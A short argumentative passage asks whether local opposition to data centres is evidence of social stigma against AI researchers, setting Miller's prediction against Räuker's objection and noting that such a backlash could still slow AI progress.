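Opposition to data centres is even weaker evidence of stigma against researchers. To test Miller's extreme prediction, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would rent a flat to an AI researcher, or be ashamed of a son or daughter who became one. Räuker's objection is incomplete, however, because it addresses only the most dramatic passage in the essay. Data centres supply the computing power that AI companies need, so if enough towns refuse them, a backlash could slow AI progress even while researchers remain respectable.
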